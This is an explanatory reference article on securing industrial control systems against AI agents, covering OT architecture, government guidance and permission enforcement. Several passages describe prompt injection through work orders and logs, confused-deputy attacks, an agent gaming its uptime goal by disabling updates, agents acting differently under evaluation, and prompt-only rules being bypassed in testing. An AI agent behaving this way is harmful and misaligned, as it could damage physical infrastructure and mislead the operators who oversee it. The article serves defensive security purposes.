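# Operational technology controls and limits on AI-agent permissions in energy, transport and defence

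## Industrial control systems, AI agents and their permissions

Operational technology (OT) is the programmable hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment and processes, such as turbines, pipeline valves, railway signals, fuel pumps and building ventilation. Power grids, gas pipelines, railways and military bases depend on it. Early OT used specialised equipment on isolated networks, separate from office computing. Operators have since connected much of it to company networks and the internet, and some are now adding artificial intelligence (AI). The newest form is the AI agent, software in which an AI model, usually a large language model, chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a database query or a command to another program.

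An operator can limit an AI agent through operational technology (OT) controls and through permissions. OT controls protect the industrial network and its equipment regardless of who or what is acting on them. Segmentation, for example, divides a network into zones and allows only listed connections between them. A permission is an enforced right of a particular identity, such as a person's or program's account, to perform a given operation on a given system. Security engineers aim for least privilege, which means giving each user or program only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. Tightening either set of limits costs money, causes downtime or makes the agent less useful, and the size of these effects depends on how industrial control systems work.

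### From the sensor to the control room

The basic unit of industrial control is the loop. A sensor measures a physical quantity, such as the pressure in a pipe, and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares it with a set point, the value operators want, then computes a correction and sends a command to an actuator, such as a valve, breaker, switch or motor. The sensor then measures the new pressure, and the loop repeats. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, gives cycle times for these loops ranging from milliseconds to minutes. Engineers sometimes nest loops so that the result of one determines the set point of another. Software that has no direct control over a valve can therefore move it by changing a set point two loops further up.

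In most plants the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives motors, valves or breakers. Operators see readings and change set points on a screen called the human-machine interface, and a database called a historian stores a record of the process. When equipment is spread along a pipeline or across a rail network, operators in a control centre use SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) software to monitor and command many controllers at once. A SCADA server polls its field sites at fixed intervals, every 5 or 60 seconds in one of NIST's examples, and sends new set points when needed. In NIST's railway example, the server collects the status of trains, signals and traction power, and can stop a train before it enters a flooded section. Refineries and power stations, which have all their equipment on one site, usually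 use a distributed control system for similar work.

Hazardous processes also have an independent safety system, which forces the process into a safe state when a limit is passed, regardless of what the normal controls are doing. It has its own sensors, logic, and valves or breakers. Engineers traditionally kept it physically separate from the control system so that a fault in one could not disable the other. Some newer products join the two, which gives operators more information about the state of the safety equipment but reduces that separation.

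The Purdue model is the usual way to describe an industrial network. It divides the network into layers, from field devices (level 0) to business systems (levels 4 and 5). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies used the model to classify AI applications in their *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025).

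| Purdue level | What it holds | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training predictive models |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or keep a known safe state |
| 2 | SCADA, distributed control systems, operator screens | Early signs of equipment faults, with an alert to the operator |
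| 3 | Site-wide supervision, historians | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business and corporate networks | Language models and agents for workflow, analysis of OT and office data for threats |

A careful operator places a buffer network, often called a demilitarised zone, between levels 3 and 4 so that no traffic passes directly from the offices to the plant. According to CISA, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, often on data exported from the plant. An agent at level 4 or 5 has to send any command down through the buffer and every layer beneath it.

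### Why a plant is not an office

A failed controller can burst a pipe, whereas a failed office computer loses time or data. NIST therefore ranks human safety first in OT and protection of the process second, and rejects any security measure that impairs safety. In an emergency, a locked control-room screen may prevent the operator from issuing the shutdown command, so NIST wants access to be strict without hampering the operator.

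OT equipment also lasts longer than office equipment, 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer compared with three to five. Many controllers lack the memory or computing power for encryption, error logging or even passwords, and some machines run operating systems whose vendors no longer issue patches. When a patch exists, both the vendor and the plant have to test it, and installing it may require an outage that the operator must schedule days or weeks ahead. A customer who adds another firm's security software without the vendor's approval can lose the vendor's support.

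For AI agents, the most important gap is in the protocols that industrial devices use to exchange readings and commands. The OPC Foundation's *Secure Deployment of Industrial Communication Protocols* (2026), which comes from the protocol bodies themselves, acknowledges that many deployments still lack authentication, the check a device makes on who sent a message. Without it, an intruder on the network can impersonate a device or alter a message in transit, according to CISA guidance from February 2026 quoted by MeriTalk. Secure versions of the protocols have existed for more than two decades.

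Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* reports the reasons operators gave CISA in interviews for their reluctance to adopt these protocols. Upgrading a component can cost as much as the component did. Certain protection messages must arrive within 3 milliseconds, and operators doubt that older devices could check a signature in that time. They also worry that an expired certificate would make a device drop a critical safety message. These concerns come from interviews, not measured failures. Some operators also assumed that security meant encrypting everything, which they expected to cause trouble with monitoring. Signing alone would not cause that trouble, because it leaves a message's contents readable while proving where the message came from and that nobody changed it.

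A PLC that cannot identify who sent a command cannot give an AI agent narrower permissions than a human operator. The SCADA server, a gateway or the network has to enforce those limits instead.

### Fixed logic, learned models and agents

Plants have run on automation for decades, and most of it is fixed control logic. An engineer writes a rule, the programmable logic controller (PLC) executes it in every cycle, and the same inputs in the same state give the same output. Engineers can test the rule beforehand and reconstruct afterwards why a valve closed. CISA classes even this logic as a form of AI that does not learn, so a survey reporting that a company "uses AI" may be referring to fixed control logic.

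A predictive machine learning model works from past data and might learn, for example, how a generator's vibration and temperature relate to later breakdowns. In a fictional business case from CISA, the model must warn of a failure 30 days ahead, and the operator hopes to cut downtime by 25%. Such a model can be wrong, and its accuracy can drift as the process changes, but its output is still a number or a warning of a type its designers chose in advance.

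An agent built on a language model is far more open-ended. It takes in instructions and data as text, its developers usually leave some randomness in its output, and it may combine its tools in a sequence nobody specified. It can also hallucinate, producing a plausible but false reading or explanation. The 2025 guidance concludes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

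Agents can nonetheless do control work, at least in the laboratory. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) describes a system in which one agent proposes a move, a simulation tests it and a validator checks the outcome against rules. If the validator rejects the proposal, it goes back to the agent with the reasons. If the attempts run out, the system hands control to a conservative fallback policy or a human operator. The first experiment used 180 randomly generated problems, in which the model had to find a permitted route from a fault state back to normal operation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two OpenAI models since superseded, found a valid route every time within five retries.

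In the second experiment, a language model adjusted two heaters to hold a target temperature against disturbances. It did about as well as a PID controller, the standard feedback formula, which corrects according to the size, accumulated sum and rate of change of the error. The model also sometimes failed to follow instructions and approximated the physics crudely. Matching a formula that runs on a cheap controller is a weak reason to put a language model in the control loop. Fault recovery is a better reason, because serious faults are rare, operators get little practice with them, and they must often make decisions during a flood of alarms.

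### Six levels of authority

The same model can be harmless in one role and dangerous in another, so it helps to grade agents by how much they are permitted to do. The following ordering is original to this reference.

1. Read: the agent sees data and reports on it.
2. Advise: it recommends an action, which a person may carry out from his or her own account.
3. Draft a change: it prepares the new set point or the new controller code in finished form, but has no means of loading it.
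4. Act on approval: it sends the command itself, once a named person has authorised that command.
5. Act within fixed limits: it sends commands without asking, inside bounds that conventional software enforces, such as a highest and lowest pressure.
6. Act freely: it sends whatever commands it chooses, and only the plant's ordinary protections stand in the way.

The largest step is from level 3 to level 4, where the agent first gets permission to write to the control system. Up to level 3, an agent's mistake takes effect only if a person carries it out. From level 4 onwards, preventing harmful mistakes depends on the safeguards around that permission. Vyas and Mercangöz's bench controller belongs at level 5, with the validator and the fallback as its limits.

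An agent's formal level can overstate how much human oversight it has. If a tired operator approves every request within two seconds, an agent at level 4 is in practice acting freely. Level 1 also carries risk, because an agent that reads network diagrams, asset inventories and descriptions of control logic can leak them, and CISA counts these among the data that attackers value most. An operator can set different levels for different equipment, for instance by letting the same agent adjust a cooling fan on its own but only advise on the turbine.

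### One command at a gas compressor station

Compressor stations push natural gas along a pipeline. *SCADA and Telemetry in Natural Gas Operations* (Treat, 2023) describes the usual layout. Each compressor has a unit PLC, which the compressor's manufacturer normally supplies. A station PLC collects data from all the units, along with pressures, valve positions and readings from fire and gas detectors. A large station may have dozens of PLCs. The SCADA host exchanges data with the station PLC, and human operators called gas controllers monitor and command the pipeline from the host's screens. Optimisation programs run above the SCADA host and calculate cheaper ways to move the gas. An AI agent would fit naturally among these programs.

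Suppose such an agent is connected to the business network, may act once it has approval, and concludes that the station should partly open a bypass valve, which lets gas flow around the compressors. In this example, the agent would need eight permissions before the valve could move.

The agent needs six permissions. The first is read access to the station's pressures, flows and valve positions. The operator can grant this on a copy of the data outside the OT network, in line with CISA's encouragement to push data out instead of letting AI systems reach in. The second is the right to call the tool that submits control requests, where a policy gate, which is conventional software, can check each request against fixed rules. The third is a firewall rule that lets this one machine reach this one server through the buffer zone. The fourth is an account on the SCADA host, separate from the agent's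 business network account if the operator follows NIST. The fifth is a role for that account that lets the agent command this valve as well as view it. The sixth is a named gas controller's approval for the specific valve and position that the agent requested.

The SCADA host does not pass the agent's identity to the station PLC. On an unauthenticated protocol, the host's only credential is its place on the network. The seventh permission is therefore a PLC setting that allows remote commands from that host. The eighth is in the PLC's own logic, which must allow the valve to move in the station's current condition. A manual from Enerflex, a maker of compressor packages, shows similar logic in a unit controller, which checks a list of conditions before it starts the machine and shuts it down when readings leave preset limits. An electrical output drives the valve only after all these permissions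 are in place.

Rewriting the PLC's program would require a different kind of permission. NIST tells operators to leave a controller's key switch in the "Run" position unless someone is programming it, so under that rule a person has to turn a key before any new logic goes in.

Other protections do not depend on an agent's permissions. The *Compressor stations* provisions of the US Code of Federal Regulations require relief valves or similar devices that keep the pressure from exceeding the permitted maximum by more than 10 percent. The code also requires an automatic device that stops engines before they overspeed, and a shutdown or alarm on every compressor for poor cooling or lubrication. Operators must test each remote-control shutdown device at least once every calendar year. A relief valve opens at its set pressure whatever the agent has ordered. But these devices guard against only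 a few outcomes, mainly burst pipes and wrecked machines. None of them prevents an agent from shutting down a working compressor in midwinter, because a stopped compressor counts as safe.

### Three kinds of exposure

An AI agent can harm such a station in three ways. The operator's own agent may err or exceed its task. An outsider may hijack that agent, for example by prompt injection, which means planting text in material the agent reads, such as a maintenance log, to make it follow the outsider's instructions. An attacker may also use their own agent to find and exploit weaknesses in the network.

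Permission limits work against both an agent's mistakes and hijacking, because in both cases the agent uses permissions that the operator granted. If the agent's role on the SCADA host covers only one bypass valve, it cannot close the main line through that host, even if it misreads a pressure or follows an instruction planted by an attacker. It can still misuse the bypass valve, so the limits restrict the damage but do not prevent all of it.

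An attacker's agent has no such role and does not request one. Narrow permissions help only slightly against it, by limiting what it can reach with credentials stolen from the operator's agent. It would look for ordinary weaknesses. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists outdated software, weak authentication, poor segmentation, insecure protocols and exposed remote access as the ways attackers cause OT incidents.

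OT controls that close those gaps help with all three exposures. If only the SCADA host can reach the station PLC, a misbehaving agent on the business network cannot reach it directly, whether the cause is the agent's own error, a hijacker or an attacker. Command signing blocks any sender without the right key, and a relief valve releases excess pressure regardless of who sent the command. An operator that can afford only one improvement therefore gets broader protection from segmentation than from carefully tailoring an agent's permissions, although segmentation alone will not stop a bad command sent through the permitted channel.

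Lee (2026) reports in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that a group known as KAMACITE spent months mapping control loops across US infrastructure. Such groups locate engineering workstations and copy configuration files and alarm data until they understand a process well enough to disrupt it. Lee runs Dragos, a company that sells OT security. He does not describe the KAMACITE campaign as the work of AI agents, but it consisted largely of patient reading, which language models are good at.

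### How much AI operators use

Adoption figures range from 5% to 61%, largely because the surveys measure different things. The highest comes from Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report* (2026), a survey of more than 1,000 decision-makers in 19 countries. Of these, 61% said they were deploying AI at scale in industrial operations (41% across multiple sites and 20% in mature form), another 25% were in early deployment, and 14% were exploring or piloting. The question covered AI of every kind, from cameras that inspect products to maintenance forecasts, and Cisco sells the networks these systems run on.

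Figures for agents are lower. S&P Global found that 27% of energy and utility companies called agentic AI "fully integrated" across the organisation, against 35% for generative AI, but this covers billing departments and call centres as well as control rooms. The best recent figure for OT alone comes from a Takepoint Research survey, which Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) summarises. Only 5.0% of respondents had agentic AI in production for an OT security function, and another 16.2% had a pilot or proof of concept. Nozomi and a second security vendor sponsored the work, and the announcement gives no sample size. The survey covered only cybersecurity, so it does not measure how many agents help to run a process. There is no count of those, but Lee writes that early adopters are moving AI into the control loop and that some are exploring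 agents in battery, solar and wind farms and in mining.

None of these figures separates agents that advise from agents that act, but the uses that respondents named give a partial answer. The most common uses in the Takepoint survey were threat detection and alerting (33.8%) and network monitoring (31.5%), which only require an agent to read and advise. CISA's list of uses suggests the same for language models, which it places mainly on the business side, though the small models in some PLCs may already act within fixed limits. Most agents in OT today are therefore probably at the two lowest levels, but nobody has published a measurement.

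Commercial pressure favours the higher levels. Cisco says that scaling AI requires a shift from human-in-the-loop workflows to machine-to-machine decisions. Few operators have prepared for this. In the Takepoint survey, only 11.9% had formally reviewed which of their AI systems' decisions could affect the physical process, safety equipment or plant operations.

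## The December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology

Operators who want an official view of what AI may do in a plant usually start with *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, dated 3 December 2025. CISA and ASD's ACSC (the cyber security centre of Australia's signals intelligence agency) wrote it with seven partners: the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI, and the national cyber agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. BP contributed, as did several companies that sell security or network products to plants, including Cisco, Darktrace and Nozomi Networks.

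The agencies ask operators to understand AI, to consider whether the plant needs it, to govern and test it, and to build in oversight and ways to fail safely. Before buying anything, an operator should check whether an established technology would do the same job. NSA (2025) summarises the advice as integrating AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks.

### Sending data out instead of letting the AI in

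The agencies prefer to supply an AI system with plant data by having a machine inside the plant push selected readings to a staging server in the buffer zone, where the AI works on the copy. The firewall then needs no rule that lets the AI platform open a connection into the OT network. Giving the platform an account on the historian is easier, but it creates a standing route into the OT network for anyone who takes over the platform.

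An ordinary firewall lets replies back in over a connection the plant has opened. A data diode blocks them because its hardware can carry signals in only one direction.

The AI then works with data that may be slightly old, and it cannot request readings that nobody chose to export. Vendors cannot use the link to log in and make repairs. Staff have to maintain the export list and audit the staging server. The copied data also becomes a target. The agencies warn that a central store of process data helps an attacker plan a more precise physical effect, and that readings used in training may persist in the model long after the plant would have discarded them.

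One-way transfer also limits the AI's authority. An agent behind a diode can read data, advise and draft changes, but it cannot send commands back through the diode. An operator that wants the agent to act has to build a second, inbound path and protect it separately.

### Limits on active control

For that inbound path, the agencies recommend limiting "active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop", but do not forbid it. They cite safety and latency as reasons, and add that when an AI system directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

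If an AI system only makes recommendations, the guidance suggests putting them through the plant's existing change-management process, so that they get the same review as an engineer's proposals. If AI is updating control logic, the guidance recommends requiring a person to step in at certain points, such as when a safety threshold is reached, the AI's output conflicts with an independent sensor, or the state of the process changes.

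The agencies leave the specific checks to the operator. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS Institute's 2026 survey on AI threats to industrial systems, suggests some in Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026). He recommends testing an AI-generated set point against equipment specifications, as control systems already do with values a human operator enters. Further checks between the AI and the controller should reject values outside equipment limits, cap the speed of a change and flag anything outside the normal operating range. A person should approve changes that affect safety.

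The cap on speed matters because an acceptable set point can still cause damage if the process reaches it too fast. For example, a boiler may run safely at either of two temperatures but crack if it goes from one to the other within a minute.

Human approval takes staff time and rules out using the AI for fast decisions. A protection relay must act within milliseconds, which is too fast for a person or a language model, so conventional logic has to keep doing that work. The AI can still help with slower decisions, such as which compressor to run tonight, where a few minutes' delay does little harm.

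### Why language models should not make safety decisions

The agencies' firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly" should not make safety decisions. They mean functional safety, the protection of people, property and the environment from a process that has gone wrong. Such decisions include whether to trip a turbine, but usually not when to order a spare bearing.

The agencies' stated reason is reliability, including the risk of hallucination. Two other points in the guidance support it. Engineers often cannot reconstruct why a model produced an output, which makes errors hard to diagnose, and AI systems may not meet safety certification standards. The agencies call it an open question whether tools for explaining AI decisions are adequate for OT.

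Better models weaken the reliability argument but don't remove it, because a safety function needs evidence about rare failures. IEC 61508, the international standard for functional safety, has four integrity levels, and at the second a function that acts on demand must fail less than once in 100 demands. Vyas and Mercangöz's agents solved all 180 fault-recovery problems, but that result shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1.7%. Showing a rate below 1% would take about 300 trials without a failure, and the third level, which is ten times stricter, would take about 3,000. The trials would also have to resemble real emergencies, and a new version of the model would need new trials. A relay with fixed logic is far easier to certify, because engineers can analyse every state it can enter.

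The words "almost certainly" leave room for exceptions, but the agencies do not say what would justify one. It is also not always obvious which decisions count as safety decisions. An agent that recommends postponing an inspection is nominally making a maintenance decision, but it may also be deciding how long a worn safety valve stays in service.

### Logs, fallbacks and vendors' AI features

If an AI system contributes to an incident, investigators need to know which actions it took. The agencies want operators to log its inputs and outputs under an identity distinct from any ordinary user or machine account. (The May 2026 guidance on agents covers how an agent should hold its credentials.) Many controllers keep few logs or none, so the record has to come from the SCADA host or a gateway, and someone has to store and review it.

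The agencies also ask operators to set thresholds at which a process drops back to non-AI control. If a model adjusts the temperature of a furnace, for example, the operator might specify that a conventional controller takes over when the temperature strays more than five degrees from target or the model misses two control cycles in a row. Software outside the model has to check these thresholds, since a model that has drifted may classify its own output as normal. The conventional controller also has to track the current output while it waits, so that the heating doesn't jump at handover.

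Keeping a fallback means maintaining two ways of running the process. Engineers must keep the old controller tuned, and if the last resort is manual operation, staff must practise it. In a SANS survey of 696 practitioners, described in Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack, but their engineers aren't so sure* (2026), only 15% thought their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours without central control. Another 40% did not know. These answers concern the loss of SCADA or a distributed control system, which is much worse than the loss of an AI optimiser, but they suggest that conventional automation is a far better fallback than manual control.

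Vendors now build AI into OT devices, sometimes without the operator asking for it, and this AI may need an internet connection to work. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to negotiate contracts that state what the AI features do, where the models run and when the operator can switch them off. The vendor should disclose any sign that its AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Operators should also ask whether the product can work on site without continuous access to the vendor's cloud.

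An operator that switches a feature off or refuses the connection loses whatever the vendor delivers through it, which may include updates and remote diagnosis. Some operators depend too heavily on their vendor to insist on such terms. In the same SANS survey, 58% of respondents said their operations would be down within a year if their main automation vendor disappeared.

Testing should begin away from the live plant. Operators can start with a rough simulation, which allows many quick trials, and then move to more realistic non-production systems that include real hardware. Only then should the AI go into production, where testing continues. Virtual controllers speed up testing when operators don't need to model the physical effects. A realistic test bench requires buying a second set of equipment just for testing, so a small utility may have to rely on the vendor's test results.

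### The generator example

In the agencies' fictional business case, a model must warn of generator failures 30 days ahead. The operator wants it to cut downtime by 25%, lower maintenance costs by 15%, and improve overall equipment effectiveness (a standard measure that combines availability, speed and quality of output) by 10%. The system needs historical sensor readings and maintenance records. It must protect the data in transit and in storage, log every access, and keep its traffic from pushing network use above 80% of bandwidth. False alarms must be rare enough not to wear out the staff.

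The last requirement is harder to meet than it looks. If two of an operator's 100 generators will fail in the coming month, a model that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of healthy machines will produce about two correct warnings and five false ones. This is why the agencies tell operators to compare false alarms with the underlying rate of real faults.

The example lists only one risk, that the operator replaces equipment too early. A missed failure is at least as serious, particularly if engineers have cut back routine inspections because they trust the model.

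The possible savings are large. Unplanned downtime costs a mean of $288,563 an hour, according to a Palo Alto Networks survey of more than 1,600 security and operations leaders covered in Help Net Security's *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (2026). At that rate, an operator that loses 40 hours a year would save about $2.9 million by cutting downtime 25%. The mean comes from a security vendor's survey of large operators, so it is weak evidence of the cost at any one generator, and the targets are invented.

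In a separate monitoring example, the agencies describe a predictive maintenance system that has read-only access to plant data and only recommends when to take equipment out of service. Ordinary statistical software checks its predictions for outliers. If the generator's operator set up its model in the same way, it could pursue all three targets without letting AI write to a control system, and would lose almost nothing under the strictest limits on the AI's authority.

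### The April 2026 guidance on zero trust

Data pushes and fallbacks do little good if an intruder can move freely inside the plant. In April 2026, five US departments and agencies addressed this problem in CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026). Zero trust means checking every access request instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. The agencies consider it neither reasonable nor feasible to apply the office version to OT unchanged, and they adapt it in ways that are directly relevant to AI agents.

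Remote users should enter only through a jump host, a hardened machine in the buffer zone that requires a second proof of identity and can record the session. The plant's user directory should be separate from the office one, so that stolen office credentials do not give access to the plant's systems. Where the equipment allows it, operators can set read and write permissions for individual data points inside a PLC. At the compressor station, an agent's host could then change the position of one bypass valve but write to nothing else in the controller.

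Operators should keep "break-glass" accounts for emergencies, when locking out an engineer can be more dangerous than letting in an intruder. These accounts bypass the normal restrictions for a short time and leave a thorough audit trail. An AI agent has no obvious need for one.

The April paper ranks signing above encryption because encryption can add latency. According to the paper, most tools that watch individual computers for intrusions depend on the vendor's cloud, which an isolated plant cannot reach, and installing one can affect a machine's warranty. An active scan to inventory equipment may knock an old device offline. The paper recommends that each change pass engineering, safety, physical, operational and maintenance reviews, with full backups before and after. These steps take skilled staff away from other work and make OT slower to change than office systems.

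Old equipment is the most expensive item. An operator can replace it or "wrap" it by putting a gateway in front of the old devices to authenticate and protect their traffic. Wrapping is quicker, but Help Net Security notes that it protects nothing beyond the gateway's coverage, so the last stretch of cable to the PLC stays open to anyone who can reach it. Adding more security products also has drawbacks. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, 59% of respondents said their tools made operations more complicated, and 56% reported higher operating costs.

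The NSA has since issued a zero trust sheet for defence systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*.

### Do existing OT standards already cover AI?

Much of this advice predates AI. The main international standards for industrial security, ISA/IEC 62443, group equipment with common security requirements into zones and connect the zones through controlled links called conduits. The operator lists what may pass through each conduit and blocks everything else.

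At the compressor station, the PLCs might form one zone, the gas detection and shutdown equipment a second, the SCADA host a third and the AI agent a fourth. The operator would define one conduit from the agent's zone to the SCADA host and another from the host to the PLCs. An attacker with full control of the agent could not use it to reach the shutdown equipment, because there would be no conduit between them.

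Some specialists think this is enough. In Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, which develops the standards, says that companies following them "should have little risk from embedded AI". He reasons that AI inside a device cannot send data out or receive outside commands unless somebody has defined a conduit for it. Lee Coffey of Rockwell Automation, a large maker of controllers, argues in the same article that AI does not fundamentally change how companies should manage security. The article also cites an IBM study in which 97% of the organisations that reported breaches of their AI models or applications lacked proper AI access controls. This gives the two men's view some support, but the breaches were in business systems, and the figure does not measure how well the controls work where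 companies have them.

The standards-first view is right about AI that communicates without permission, such as an unwanted vendor feature that contacts its maker's cloud. It is much weaker on AI that the operator has deliberately connected. A conduit controls which machines may exchange which kinds of message, but a firewall cannot distinguish a sensible command to open a valve to 90% from a ruinous one. Prompt injection can arrive in a maintenance log that the agent is supposed to read. A model that drifts because the plant has changed its fuel breaks no communication rule. CISA and ASD's ACSC also point to a gap in the standards, since current international standards for AI mostly assume office systems.

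The defenders could fairly answer that process engineers already guard against bad commands with range limits, interlocks and independent safety equipment, and that Hoffman's proposed checks extend this practice. Most of what an operator needs to contain a misbehaving AI system already exists, spread across security standards, safety standards and ordinary control engineering. These sources don't cover how much testing the model needs, how to detect drift in it, or when to take control away from it.

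The claim also assumes that plants follow the standards. SANS, citing the security company Dragos, reports that weak segmentation and implicit trust remain widespread in industrial networks and give attackers reliable routes to do damage. An operator with such a network would probably reduce risk more by enforcing zones and conduits than by adopting any AI-specific measure.

### Whether operators follow the guidance

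The guidance creates no legal duty, and its disclaimer states that all actions taken under it are voluntary. None of the operator surveys published since then includes a direct question about whether operators have adopted the guidance, but several include questions about practices it recommends.

In the SANS survey on AI threats, Help Net Security reports, 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for OT automation, production optimisation or process control. Of the operational deployments, 26% could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. Such deployments can still comply with the guidance, since a person may approve each command. But for another 26%, respondents were unsure whether the AI could write to control systems, and an operator that does not know this has not done the inventory the agencies ask for. The survey attributes this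 uncertainty to divided responsibility, with the AI platform, the cloud host and the automation vendor each supplying a part and none documenting whether the combination can send commands into the plant.

Testing is also patchy. In the Takepoint survey, which Nozomi Networks co-sponsored, just over a third of respondents had controls meant to protect AI tools from manipulation or supply-chain compromise, but only 7.6% were very confident in them because they had tested them. Grant Thornton's *Manufacturing insights* (2026) found that 7% of manufacturers had a tested plan for responding to an AI incident. It covers AI across the whole business, so the figure for plant systems could differ.

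Operators seem more cautious about how much authority they give AI. Trend's *Honeywell*, a news report on Honeywell's 2026 benchmark survey, states that 72% of respondents used AI to detect threats in OT but only 23% let it work autonomously or as an agent. In Finland, Timo Lindfors of the IT services company Advania said in ETN's *Tekoäly ei saa vielä päättää teollisuusverkoissa* that he knew of no OT environment there where AI changed the network without human approval. His customers want each proposed change and its risks explained first, and some critical sites require a second specialist to check even a human colleague's work. Lindfors would apply the same rule to AI and have it present a plan for undoing each change before making that change.

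## The May 2026 guidance on AI agents and how permission limits are enforced

The December 2025 principles cover AI of every kind. On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026) announced a companion document about agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. Six agencies from the five countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance wrote it: ASD's ACSC, CISA, the NSA, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, a legal commentary, counts more than 100 recommendations in 30 pages. The most restrictive is that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks".

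The agencies wrote mainly about agents in office IT and referred OT operators to the December principles for governance. Their advice still applies to a plant, because an agent there has an account, credentials and tools much like an office agent's.

### Five classes of risk

The agencies begin with privilege, because an agent's permissions determine how much harm it can do. Organisations often grant too many permissions at the design stage, for example by letting a calendar assistant read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Excess permissions can also spread, because an attacker who takes over one agent can steer any other agent that fully trusts it.

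Design and configuration risks come from how an organisation assembles the system. A third-party component may have more permissions than it needs, or the software may check an agent's permissions only at start-up. Poor segmentation then lets an attacker move from one agent to others.

An agent can also misbehave without an attacker. In one of the agencies' examples, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require reboots. Researchers call this specification gaming, meaning that the agent meets the wording of its goal but defeats its purpose. In a control room, an agent told to reduce the number of alarms might propose wider alarm limits. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, which weakens the evidence an operator collects before deployment.

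Structural risks arise when agents and tools depend on one another. One agent's hallucinated reading may become another agent's input, and agents tend to choose tools with persuasive descriptions, which a malicious supplier can exploit. Such failures also create accountability risks, because investigators may have to piece together scattered logs from several agents, and running the same prompt again may produce a different action.

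Of these five classes, privilege is the one the operator controls most directly. The operator can decide in advance which commands a language model's account can send, even though it cannot make the model predictable.

### Confused deputies and prompt injection

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone with fewer permissions manipulates into using its permissions on their behalf. In the agencies' example, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then sends the agent carefully worded requests to change contracts and approve payments. The agent has permission to do both. The logs show normal activity from a trusted account, so the company is slow to notice.

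In another of the agencies' scenarios, the attacker is an employee outside the privileged IT group who asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs. The agent does both because its account can write anywhere in the file system.

A contractor at a plant might have an account on the maintenance system but none on the SCADA host. If the contractor writes a work order asking for higher pressure, and an agent with SCADA access reads it and complies, the contractor has in effect gained control-room permissions. The SCADA host cannot detect this if it receives only the agent's credentials. The gate therefore needs the identity of the person who made the original request, and should allow only what both that person and the agent are permitted to do.

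*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that ties each message to a verified identity. In tests on nine scenarios, the gateway blocked five in which someone impersonated the agent's owner. A policy based only on the content of the requested action could not distinguish these cases from legitimate use.

An attacker can use prompt injection to create a confused deputy without having an account. Because a language model receives both its instructions and its working material as text, it may follow instructions contained in a vendor's email, a fault report or even a device name. The agencies recommend filters that detect malicious instructions but describe input controls as a partial mitigation. Operators should therefore assume that some injected instructions will reach the model, and should limit the actions it can take in response.

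### From design to operation

The agencies organise their recommendations by stage of a system's life cycle. At the design stage, they recommend that developers give each agent its own identity, separate agents by function, and build in points where a person can interrupt the work. During development, they recommend adversarial testing in a sandbox and a way to roll back to an earlier version that behaved well.

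The operator should give an agent narrow access at first and expand it only as the operator learns how the agent behaves. When the agent is uncertain, it should stop and refer the matter to a person. The operator should also monitor the agent's tool calls, decisions and permission changes, require human approval for high-impact actions, and withdraw access when something goes wrong.

To enforce these limits, the operator first registers each agent as a separate identity with its own cryptographic keys and denies access to any unregistered agent. If agents share an account, the operator cannot block one without blocking the others and cannot tell from the log which of them acted.

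Next, the operator replaces permanent passwords with short-lived credentials. An agent that needs to change a set point receives a credential for that operation, and the credential expires when the job ends, so it is useless to anyone who steals it later. However, the agent cannot act if the server that issues credentials fails. This is tolerable for an optimisation agent, since conventional control keeps the plant running. The zero trust guidance provides for break-glass accounts because the same failure may not be tolerable for a human operator in an emergency.

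The system has to check permission at every request. Suppose an agent starts work at 08:00 with permission to adjust a compressor, and technicians take the compressor out of service at 10:00. A system that checked only at start-up would still accept a command from the agent at 11:00. The agencies recommend a central service that verifies identity and permission for each request.

That check should happen in a policy gate outside the model, because the model may fail to follow an instruction in its prompt, such as "never exceed 70 bar". *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which a system using Claude Opus 5 allowed 53 of 59 attempts to bypass the rules when only prompts enforced them.

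The gate should hold the credential for the SCADA host, and the agent should hold only a credential for submitting requests to the gate. The firewall has to block every other route to the host. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* that their gate cannot check an action that bypasses the software it monitors, for example through a direct network connection.

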